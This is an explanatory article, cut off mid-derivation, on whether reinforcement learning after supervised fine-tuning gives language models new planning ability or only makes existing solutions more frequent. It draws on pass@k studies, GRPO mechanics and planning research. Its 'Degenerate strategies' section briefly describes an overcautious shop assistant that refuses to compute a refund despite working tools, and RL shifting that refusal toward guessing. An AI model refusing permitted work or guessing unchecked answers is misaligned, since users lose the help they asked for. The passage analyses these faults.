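# Whether reinforcement learning adds planning and removes degenerate strategies after supervised fine-tuning

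## Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the question between them

Large language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and developers usually train them in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of web pages, books and code. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to reproduce demonstrations, which are examples of a person or another model doing a task. In reinforcement learning (RL), it makes its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. According to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), the industry shifted money towards the stages after pretraining in 2024, when agents that carry out long tasks began to work.

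RL may have taught those agents to plan and broken habits such as going in circles or giving up early. It might instead have made them do more often what they could already do. A higher success rate is consistent with either explanation. Telling them apart depends on what supervised fine-tuning and RL each do to a model, and on what "new" and "planning" mean.

### One task under three training methods

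A customer might ask a shop's language-model assistant how much money is due back on order 4417. The model can call an order database, a table of return terms and a calculator. It has to look up the order's price (84.50) and category (electronics), then look up the return terms for electronics (60 per cent back), then multiply, and answer 50.70. Each call needs the result of the one before.

For SFT, a developer collects transcripts in which a competent operator makes these three calls. Training then minimises the loss

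$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the customer's question, y the demonstration of T tokens, and π the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to each token after the ones before it. RL researchers call π the policy. Suppose for simplicity that each tool call is one token, and that the model gives the demonstrated calls probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is 0.34, and the model makes all three calls in 36 per cent of attempts. If training lifts the first probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.18 and the full sequence comes out 58 per cent of the time. Nothing in the formula refers to the refund. A token that decides the outcome weighs as much as a token of politeness.

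Small mistakes can compound when a model trained by imitation acts over several steps. Understanding AI recounts how Stephane Ross, then a graduate student, trained a network to copy his driving in a video game. Ross rarely strayed from the middle of the road, so his data rarely showed how to get back to it, and one small mistake by the network led to larger ones. Ross and his adviser Drew Bagnell described this problem in 2011. In the refund task, the equivalent of straying from the middle of the road is a database error that no operator encountered while recording the demonstrations.

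RL scores the model's attempts instead of giving it a transcript to imitate. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's reward as one amount for completing the task, optional amounts for progress at individual steps, and zero otherwise. An outcome reward counts only task completion, so R = 1 if the final answer is 50.70 and R = 0 otherwise. The model may reach 50.70 by any route. If it meets the database error, retries with the order number written differently and gets the answer right, training reinforces the retry, although nobody demonstrated it.

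Much of the research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes a group of G complete attempts, called rollouts, at the same prompt. Each rollout i then gets an advantage, which is its reward compared with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

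A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the rollout and a negative one lowers it. DeepSeek scored its rollouts with a learned reward model; in the simpler form that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out, a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With eight rollouts and a reward of that kind, the formula gives these values:

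| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A group in which every rollout fails provides no training signal, since no rollout did better than the others. The formula would divide zero by zero there, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator. A rare success is strongly reinforced, partly because the formula divides by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this division gives more weight to questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and some researchers have proposed dropping it for that reason. Doing so would reduce the weight on questions with one success among many failures, which is where a strategy that is just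 emerging would show up.

Two other parts of GRPO discourage large changes to the model. One clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to move far in one update. The other is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, often the SFT model, and its weight can be zero. The group mean replaces the separate "value" network that older methods train to predict the expected reward. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) give some theoretical support for this in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, showing that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to an algorithm that has access to such a value function.

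Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) sits between imitation and GRPO. The model makes its attempts, the developer discards the failures, and SFT continues on the successes. With two successes in eight, RFT trains on those two with equal weight and ignores the other six, whereas GRPO also makes the six less likely. (Zhang and colleagues use the same abbreviation for *reinforcement* fine-tuning, a broader term.) Plain RFT collects attempts only once, from the SFT model, while "online" RFT keeps sampling from the model as it improves. In *DeepSeekMath*'s tests of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on two mathematics benchmarks, online RFT ended well ahead of plain RFT, and GRPO ended ahead of both. RFT is a useful control because, where it matches GRPO, imitating the model's own successful attempts was enough to produce the gain.

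### AlphaGo as precedent

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is the historical reason to expect RL to improve on the demonstrations a model first learns from. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network on 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time. They copied its weights into a second network, which then played against earlier versions of itself. The reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero for every move before the end. The network trained by self-play beat the purely imitative one in more than 80 per cent of their games. Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo* that the goal was to beat the best human players, "not just mimic them".

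The 80 per cent win rate comes from a clean comparison, because both networks had the same structure and starting weights. But it doesn't show that RL added planning, since a network could also become much stronger by playing good human moves more consistently. Silver and colleagues also found that the supervised network worked better than the RL network as a source of candidate moves for AlphaGo's search. They presumed this was because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL settles on the single best one.

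AlphaGo differs from language models mainly in its starting point. Before RL, its network had been trained only on human Go games. A language model starts RL after pretraining on a large part of what people have written, including troubleshooting guides, program code, and accounts of people changing their minds halfway through a problem. A strategy that appears in none of the fine-tuning demonstrations may therefore already be in the model from pretraining.

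### Four meanings of "beyond the supervised data"

The weakest claim is that the behaviour is absent from the fine-tuning demonstrations. After RL, the model retries a failed lookup with the number written differently, which no operator did in the demonstrations. If the developer publishes the demonstrations, outsiders can check this claim by searching them for such a retry.

A much stronger claim is that the behaviour is absent from pretraining as well. Outsiders can't establish this for most language models, because the corpus is either unpublished or too large to search for a strategy, which can be worded in many ways. Even insiders are cautious about such claims. OpenAI tested its early coding model Codex on 164 programming problems, all written by hand because the model had trained on much of GitHub, where solutions to existing contest problems were common. In *Evaluating Large Language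 Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) still didn't guarantee that the problems were novel. Researchers can check the claim when they train a small model from scratch on data they generated themselves.

One can also mean that the behaviour was present but rare in the starting policy (the model just before RL). Anyone who can run that model can check this by sampling from it. A single success proves that the behaviour was there, but no success in 200 independent samples shows only that its probability is below 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and RL can work with less than that. Chen and colleagues show one problem that Codex solved in 0.5 per cent of samples. At that rate, a group of eight rollouts contains a success about 4 per cent of the time, and a group of 64, the size DeepSeek used, about 27 per cent.

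The last meaning is a new combination of known parts. For example, some demonstrations might go from the order database to the return terms, and others from the return terms to the calculator, while none makes all three calls. Whether the full chain is new depends on what counts as a part. If the parts are single tokens, everything a language model writes is a recombination. An observer can check whether a combination is new only if the task has an agreed list of parts, as in a formal grammar or a game with fixed moves, and the training data are open.

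The claim "RL taught the model to retry" can be true in one of these senses and false in another. For example, the retry might be absent from the demonstrations but common in pretraining and present in one of three hundred starting rollouts.

### Measuring what a model can do at least once

The standard tool for the question of rarity is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Running k attempts once gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of samples for each problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

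$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized selections from the n samples that contain no correct one. With eight rollouts of the refund task and two correct, pass@1 is 0.25. For pass@4, there are 70 ways to pick four rollouts and 15 ways to pick four failures, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴, gives 0.68. Chen and colleagues showed that the shortcut is biased, and they used n = 200 for values of k up to 100.

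A model's pass@1 can be far below its pass@k. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the problems with one sample each and 70.2 per cent with a hundred. A training method could therefore more than double the single-attempt score without helping the model solve any new problem within a hundred samples. DeepSeek reported a similar pattern for its mathematics model, where RL improved the majority answer among K samples but not pass@K. Researchers have since disagreed about how widely this holds.

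Pass@k can be misleading too. The best sampling temperature, which sets how varied the outputs are, rises with k. For one Codex model it was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100, so a comparison at one fixed temperature can favour either model. Lucky guesses also raise pass@k. If the return terms allow only three percentages, a model that looks up the price and guesses the percentage succeeds in a third of its attempts, and almost certainly at least once in sixteen.

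### What counts as planning

Planning means choosing an action now based on its consequences several steps later. Researchers do not observe this choice directly, so they infer planning from the text a model writes, its actions, or its internal states.

Written plans are the easiest evidence of planning to collect and probably the weakest. BabyAGI, a 2023 project, prompted the language model GPT-4 in a loop to write a list of tasks and then carry them out. According to Understanding AI, the lists were mostly reasonable, but the model often failed to follow them.

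Action sequences are better evidence of planning when an early action helps only later. Looking up order 4417 earns nothing by itself, and a model could finish sooner by naming a figure at once. But a routine copied from demonstrations produces the same three calls. To distinguish planning from copying, a tester has to change the task so that the routine fails, for example by making the return terms depend on the customer's country, which requires an extra lookup at the start.

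In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning in a model's internal states. The model must hold a representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must cause it to write a context that fits the word. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that plans to say "accountant" should write "an" rather than "a". Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters, the largest model whose circuits they analysed, did so reliably. When they switched off the internal features for the planned word, performance on the "an" cases dropped. They do not count being able to read a future word off the model's activations as sufficient evidence of planning, because a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is perfectly predictable without planning.

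Models can produce equally good output through different mechanisms. Earlier work found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, selects a rhyme such as "rabbit" or "habit" before starting the second line of a couplet. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same opening line to Google's small Gemma-2-2B. It also produced a rhyme, but no internal feature passed their test for planning, and the model seems to have selected the rhyme word only at the end. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports a causally active planning site at the line break in only one of the models it examined, Gemma-3-27B.

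Nainani and colleagues also compared Gemma-2-2B before and after instruction tuning, on programming problems that the tuned version solves. The base model already planned on some of them, but less successfully, which suggests that tuning refined an existing ability. Their comparison does not isolate RL, and the planning extends only a few tokens ahead in code. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an RL-trained agent for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban whose internal plans predict the later effects of its moves and influence which move it makes. This shows that RL can produce internal plans, but it is weak evidence about language models because the agent is not one.

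### Degenerate strategies

A degenerate strategy is a habit that persists even when it does not serve the task. One such habit is repetition. An early reviewer of BabyAGI complained that it kept changing the first task on its list and never moved on to the second. In the refund task, a model with this habit would keep querying order 4417 after the database had returned the price. Another is excessive caution. An overly cautious model would tell the customer that it cannot determine the refund, even though all three tools are available and working.

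Repeating a query makes sense after a timeout, and declining to answer is right when the order does not exist. Calling either behaviour degenerate requires showing that the model keeps doing it when another available action would have done better.

GRPO with an outcome reward does not reliably remove such habits. Every token of a successful rollout gets the same advantage, so if a rollout queries the database five times and then answers correctly, training also reinforces the four useless queries. "I cannot determine this" and a wrong figure both receive zero reward, so once a few guesses happen to succeed, RL moves the model from refusing towards guessing. This removes the caution without using the return terms. If all eight rollouts loop until they run out of time, every advantage is zero and the update does not reduce the looping.

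## Mathematics and search tasks: which problems become solvable

DeepSeek's observation that RL improved the majority answer but not pass@K came from one model and two benchmarks. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern across many models and tasks by comparing pass@k before and after RL, up to large values of k. The trained model should stay ahead however many attempts both get if RL had taught it new ways of solving problems, but the starting model should catch up if RL had only made existing solutions more frequent.

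### Starting models catch up

The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Another team had trained these models with GRPO on school and competition problems, rewarding correct final answers but not format. Yue and colleagues gave the base and trained versions of each model the same prompt, without worked examples, and drew between 128 and 1,024 samples per problem.

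The RL models did better with one attempt per problem. The base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts, and usually then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, an RL model that led by nearly 30 points with few attempts still fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

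These mathematics models went straight from pretraining to RL. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on coding and visual problems, where they started from instruction-tuned models. Those experiments are more relevant to what RL adds after SFT.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and measured it at several points:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@256 |
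|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps of GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

After 150 training steps, the base and RL models score about the same at 256 attempts, with the RL model slightly ahead on MATH500. The RL model falls behind with further training. Models trained with five other RL algorithms had pass@256 scores between 67.0 and 69.7 on the Omni-MATH test set. The evidence that base models catch up is therefore stronger than the evidence that they overtake RL models, because overtaking depends on how long the RL training runs.

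RL makes a model's outputs less varied, which partly explains why its pass@k is lower than the base model's. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed lower.

They go further and conclude that all the reasoning paths of the RL models already exist in the base models. One piece of evidence is perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model. The RL model's solutions had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own most typical solutions, but this test covered only two AIME problems. Their lists of solved problems also contain an exception. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems at least once, and the RL model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the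 RL model solved 20, including one that the starting model did not solve. A single problem could easily be chance, but the claim that all the paths already exist is still too strong.

SFT did better on this measure when the demonstrations came from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues compared a Qwen model with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long solutions written by its R1 reasoning model. The fine-tuned version scored clearly higher at every k. In mathematics, then, it was imitation of a stronger model that extended the range of solvable problems.

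### What "unsolved" means under a sampling budget

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.05 and k = 64, this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96 per cent. A model that fails 19 times out of 20 therefore scores almost as well at pass@64 as one that never fails, though someone who asks only once would notice a large difference. RL can therefore bring a big practical gain even when scores at large k are equal.

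The calculation also runs the other way, which is where the earlier bound of 1.5 per cent after 200 failures came from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write out the highest success rate that remains plausible after K failures in a row:

$$p \le 1 - \alpha^{1/K}$$

With α = 0.05 the bound holds at 95 per cent confidence. For different budgets it gives:

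| Samples, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of detecting a problem solved 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 47% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 92% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | over 99.9% |
| 8,192 | 0.04% | over 99.9% |

So a claim that a model never solves a problem always means that it did not solve it within the sampling budget tested. Even at a success rate of 0.29 per cent, about one in 43 GRPO groups of eight rollouts contains a success, and a training run may visit the same problem many times.

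The end of a pass@k curve is also its noisiest part for any single problem. Yue and colleagues set the number of samples n equal to the largest k they plot, so at that point the estimator no longer averages anything, and one lucky sample changes a problem from "unsolved" to "solved".

The exact sign test is a simple check for such comparisons. It ignores the problems that both models solve or both miss, and gives the probability that a fair coin would split the rest at least as unevenly. On AIME 2024, the base model solved four problems that the RL model missed, and the reverse never happened. A fair coin would produce a 4 to 0 split in either direction 12.5 per cent of the time, so the AIME result alone does not show that RL narrowed the range of problems the model can solve. The case for narrowing depends on the same tendency appearing across many benchmarks and models.

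### Longer training

One reply is that the RL runs were too short, or that mathematics was the wrong place to look. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged RL does expand what a model can solve. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes ProRL's position as being that RL fails to expand what a model can solve only in specialised fields where the base model was already well trained, and that models can gain substantially elsewhere. ProRL starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions, so it is a case of RL after SFT. It then runs a modified GRPO for a long time and periodically resets the reference model to keep exploration going.

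Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, tested its models with many more samples per problem. They note that a language model's output layer gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite text is in the model's support (the set of texts with nonzero probability) both before and after training. In this strict sense, RL cannot add anything. (The usual sampling settings do cut off the least likely tokens, so a few texts become unreachable in practice.) But RL can change whether a correct solution is likely enough to turn up. Wu and colleagues therefore count a problem as supported if at least one of a fixed number of samples passes the checker, with up to 8,192 samples for mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 for most other tasks.

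| Model after RL | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 1B (mathematics only) | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more solvable problems than it gained. The differences for Phi-4 and OLMo-2 could be due to chance, but the difference for ProRL's second version, which gained 48 problems and lost 175, could not. Its losses are still small compared with the 2,388 problems that it and its starting model both solve.

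The averages hide large differences between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL's first version answered 96 per cent of questions correctly at the first attempt, against 12 per cent for its starting model, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL solved 28 per cent with one attempt, against 4 per cent for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30 per cent and the starting model 40 per cent. The best evidence for ProRL's claim comes from three other puzzles, where it stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts.

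Wu and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the three exceptions. One is that RL makes each step of a solution reliable enough for the whole solution to succeed. Suppose a puzzle needs ten correct operations in a row and the model gets each right half the time. The model then solves the puzzle in about one attempt in a thousand. If RL raises the success rate of each operation to 90 per cent, the model solves it in about 35 per cent of attempts. Under most limits on the number of attempts, the puzzle goes from unsolvable to routine, even though the model has learned no new operation.

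The other explanation is answer format. ProRL had trained on this family of puzzles and had learned the answer format that the checker accepted, while its starting model often wrote correct fractions or digit sequences in a form that the checker rejected. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and repaired such answers before scoring, which ProRL's original evaluation did not do. The three exceptions remained after these repairs, but some of the advantage originally reported for ProRL on these puzzles may have come from formatting.

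They also compared SFT with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using the same starting model (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) and the same problems (DeepMath-103K). At 256 samples, SFT matched or improved on the starting model's coverage on all six mathematics benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored 41 per cent with one attempt, against 36 per cent for SFT, but SFT was ahead with 256 attempts, by 67 per cent to 55. This agrees with what Yue and colleagues found for SFT on R1's solutions.

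### Lucky answers

All these mathematics scores are based only on the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Random guessing has a 64 per cent chance of finding the answer at least once in 1,024 attempts, and is almost certain to find it in 8,192.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object to pass@k for this reason. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) and the answer are correct. They conclude that RL does promote correct reasoning. If many of the base model's late successes are guesses, then it catches up partly because its guesses are varied, and RL would look worse simply because it makes a model settle on fewer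 answers. Wu and colleagues did find that final answers became more concentrated after RL in every comparison they made.

Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand to check whether correct answers came from valid reasoning. In GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they looked at those that each model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. The base model had at least one correctly reasoned solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes guess without any reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems it solved, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six, excluding one ambiguous case, and the RL model had it for four of six.

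These checks cover few problems, but they show that the base model's rare successes are often real. They also suggest that luck inflates both curves by a similar amount. Coding is a better test because a program is unlikely to pass a whole test suite by luck, and base models caught up there too. In Wu and colleagues' larger samples, ProRL's first version gained 10 problems and lost 21 on LiveCodeBench v5, a coding benchmark. Wen and colleagues' objection seems most serious for AIME scores at thousands of samples, where a correct final answer is very weak evidence of correct reasoning. It does less to weaken the general finding that base models catch up.

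### Adding a few worked solutions

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail, so problems at the edge of a model's ability contribute least to its training. To address this, Cai and colleagues sampled up to 256 attempts at each training problem and identified the problems that the model solved very rarely or never. They obtained worked solutions to 20 to 43 of these from a teacher model and used them for a short round of SFT. They then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty and repeated the whole cycle three times.

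Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas with ordinary GRPO it fell by 0.5 points. The starting models had failed to solve 538 problems within 256 attempts, and 226 of these became solvable. The total number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so 38 problems that the starting models had solved must have become unsolved after training. These counts are approximate. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the published percentages imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the reported count is 86.

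This result does not show that RL alone expands what a model can solve, because the study has no version trained only on the teacher's solutions. It compares the starting model, ordinary GRPO and the full cycle. Yue and colleagues found that SFT on a strong teacher's solutions widened coverage, so the missing version is the obvious control. The model may learn the new method from the worked solutions and become reliable at it through GRPO, which is how Cai and colleagues describe the process.

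The starting scores are also suspiciously low. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved only 16.7 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts. Wu and colleagues measured 83.3 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with the same number of attempts. Something in the evaluation probably lowered the larger model's score, perhaps a limit on output length. If so, part of the improvement may come from learning to finish within that limit.

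### Search agents and the number of rounds

A mathematics problem calls for one long answer, whereas an agent acts, sees what happened and acts again. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that RL might need this kind of interaction to produce anything new. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with a search agent in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* They define the capability boundary as the set of problems that a model can solve at least once.

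PASS@(k,T) is pass@k with each attempt limited to T rounds of search. T matters because some questions need searches in sequence. For example, an agent has to identify a film's director before it can look up the director's nationality. In principle, a thousand attempts with one search each should not make up for not having a second search.

Zhai and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already had general instruction tuning, and trained two versions on the same 200 questions. The SFT version imitated one demonstration per question, which they built from a template and the dataset's notes on which articles contain the answer. The RL version used GRPO with groups of eight and a reward of 1 for an exactly matching answer. The search tool covered ten paragraphs per question, two of them relevant.

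The test had three types of task with 100 problems each. Mathematics problems without any search tool served as a control. Comparison questions need two lookups that do not depend on each other. Bridge questions, such as the one about the director, need two lookups in order. Zhai and colleagues ran 64 rollouts per problem at each depth. The table shows how many problems each version solved at least once, with up to five searches on the two search tasks:

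| Task | Starting model | SFT | RL | RL gained / lost against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 / 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 / 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 / 1 |

On bridge questions, the RL model was slightly worse with one attempt (33.5 per cent against 36.3), about even with four, and four points ahead with 64 attempts. This is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded the range of problems the agent can solve, but only on tasks that require gathering information in sequence.

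The numbers are too small to establish this. If each of six problems were equally likely to switch in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22 per cent of the time. The mathematics control shows that problems switch easily, since six switched there too, three in each direction. The SFT model gained five mathematics problems and lost none, although its training contained no mathematics.

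Zhai and colleagues defend the result with a bootstrap, which redraws the 64 rollouts using each problem's observed success rate, and point out that the number of problems gained stays well above zero. But that number can never be negative, so sampling noise alone pushes it above zero. Gains should be compared with losses, and those intervals overlap, with 2 to 8 problems gained and 1 to 5 lost. The bootstrap also puts the RL model's average at 77.2 solved bridge questions instead of 81. A fall of that size is possible only if the model solved at least ten of the 81 in just one or a few of the 64 rollouts.

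Other versions of the RL model did less well. A checkpoint from 150 steps earlier solved 78 bridge questions, one more than the starting model. A variant with an added reward for exploration, whose training stopped early, also solved 78.

The link to sequential search is weaker still. RL gained five problems and lost one on comparison questions too, where the lookups are independent. The results by search depth point the same way:

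| Searches allowed | Starting model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 20 | 9 |
| 1 | 67 | 54 | 71 |
| 2 | 76 | 72 | 80 |
| 3 | 76 | 75 | 78 |
| 5 | 77 | 73 | 81 |

These are bridge questions solved at least once in 64 rollouts. The starting model solves 67 of them with a single search, so most don't require a chain of searches when the model gets 64 attempts. It may already know some of the facts, or it may find the second article directly because there are only ten paragraphs to search. If RL had taught the agent to plan a sequence of searches, the RL model's lead should grow once a second search becomes available. Its lead is four questions with one search, when chaining is impossible, and is still four questions with five searches.

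On comparison questions, raising the limit from two searches to five lowers the starting model's single-attempt score from 31.6 to 18.6 per cent, but the RL model's only from 29.9 to 27.8. Perhaps the starting model wastes the extra rounds and RL partly corrects this. If so, RL would be removing a degenerate strategy. Zhai and colleagues do not report what the model does with those rounds, so this is a guess.

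### RL against SFT on the same questions

The difference between the two trained models is better supported. The RL model solved nine bridge questions that the SFT model missed, and missed one that the SFT model solved. Ten flips of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about 2 per cent of the time. Because this is one of several comparisons in the study, the evidence is somewhat weaker than it would be from a single test.

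Zhai and colleagues attribute the gap to the learning signal, because both models trained on the same 200 questions. But the training differed in other ways, as the SFT model saw 200 demonstrations written to a template while the RL model learned from about 16,000 of its own attempts. The SFT model's searches also became much more uniform, which limits how much repeated sampling can help. In 64 rollouts, it produced about 15 different search sequences per question, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the RL model.

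The result therefore shows that GRPO did better than imitating a small, rigid set of demonstrations. The study does not include rejection fine-tuning on the model's own successful searches, which would show whether varied training examples are enough to close the gap. Wu and colleagues found the opposite, with SFT keeping more problems solvable than RL did, which is a further reason not to generalise from these 200 templates.

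### Reweighting and new capability

Zhai and colleagues also examined how the RL model's behaviour had changed. The starting model assigned high probability to the RL model's search queries and somewhat lower probability to its reasoning about the results. They then read the five bridge questions that only the RL model solved. In all five, the starting model had found the paragraph with the connecting name but failed to use the name properly in the next search. The RL model's first search was nearly identical, but it then copied the name into its second.

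One proposed mechanism is reweighting, in which RL makes some of the starting model's existing strategies more likely but adds few new ones. This fits the claim that RL makes more questions solvable within 64 attempts. If reweighting raises a question's success rate from 0.5 per cent to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 27 per cent to 96 per cent.

It does not fit their stronger claim that the gained problems lay outside the starting model's reach "at any sampling budget". Their formal definition of the boundary assumes unlimited attempts, which means that even a strategy the starting model rarely uses will eventually succeed. Reweighting can produce new behaviour only in the sense that the behaviour was rare before. Copying a name from one search into the next is a useful multi-step habit, and RL may well have strengthened it, but by their own account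 the starting model already had it.

Sampling the starting model more on the five questions would check this with little compute. After 64 failures, its success rate on each could still be as high as 4.6 per cent. Drawing 1,024 samples per question, as in the rewrite-grammar experiments below, would take 5,120 rollouts, about a sixth of the number the study used to evaluate one model on one type of search question. If the true rate on a question is 0.5 per cent, 1,024 samples would include at least one success with a probability above 99 per cent.

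## Path-finding in graphs: what imitation and exploration each learn

A chain of searches, such as film to director to nationality, is a path through a graph in which each node is a state of the search and each edge is a step to another state. Researchers can list every path that a small model knew before RL if they trained it from scratch on an artificial graph, but they can't do this for a model like Qwen2.5. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) used such graphs to prove what SFT and two kinds of RL learn, then trained models to check the proofs.

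### What SFT learns from demonstrated paths

The model's vocabulary has one token for each node, plus an end marker. A training sequence gives the source, the target and then a path. For example, "A D A B C D" gives source A, target D and the path A B C D. The main experiments used a random graph of 100 nodes, in which each possible edge existed with probability 0.15. About a fifth of the connected source–target pairs were used for training, with ten random-walk paths for each, and the rest were used for testing. The model was a transformer with one layer and one attention head.

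The proofs assume that the model's choice of next node depends only on the target and the current node. The trained models did attend mostly to the target, which supports the assumption here, but it would be a strong restriction on a language model that can reread its own reasoning. Under this assumption, the SFT loss is lowest when

$$P(v \mid t,u)=\frac{N(t,u,v)}{\sum_{v'}N(t,u,v')}$$

where t is the target, u the current node, v the next node, and N the number of times the three occur together in the demonstrations. SFT therefore learns how often each step was taken on the way to each target. If a target and a current node never occur together, the denominator is zero and any distribution is equally good.

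A five-node graph shows what this leaves out. Its edges are A→B, B→C, C→D and A→E, and E is a dead end. The demonstrations are A→B→C, C→D and A→E. The first two together imply a route from A to D that nobody demonstrated.

| Target | Current node | Next node in the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| C | A | B |
| C | B | C |
| D | C | D |
| E | A | E |
| D | A | none |
| D | B | none |

To get from A to D, the model needs the row for target D and current node A, but that row is empty. A person would reason that B leads to C and C leads to D, so B leads to D. The model can minimise the SFT loss without learning this property, called transitivity. A real network shares weights between rows, so it may well learn that the exits from A are B and E. But its training would still give it no basis for choosing B over E, the dead end.

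Wang and colleagues also studied Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a player rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Four blocks allow 73 arrangements, each of which became a node in the graph, and the model trained on 50,000 paths between them. Every edge appeared in the data at least once, but the model learned the rare ones poorly during SFT. After RL, its weights matched the true edges more closely. This experiment does not test generalisation, because the training data covered every pair of arrangements and the model saw each arrangement as a single token that did not describe the blocks.

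### Policy gradient as imitation of successes

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method. It samples attempts and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. The expected reward on a prompt x is the sum of π(y|x)R(y) over all possible attempts y. Because ∇π = π∇log π, the gradient of this sum is the average of R(y)∇log π(y|x) over the model's own attempts. If N₊ of N sampled attempts succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the failures drop out:

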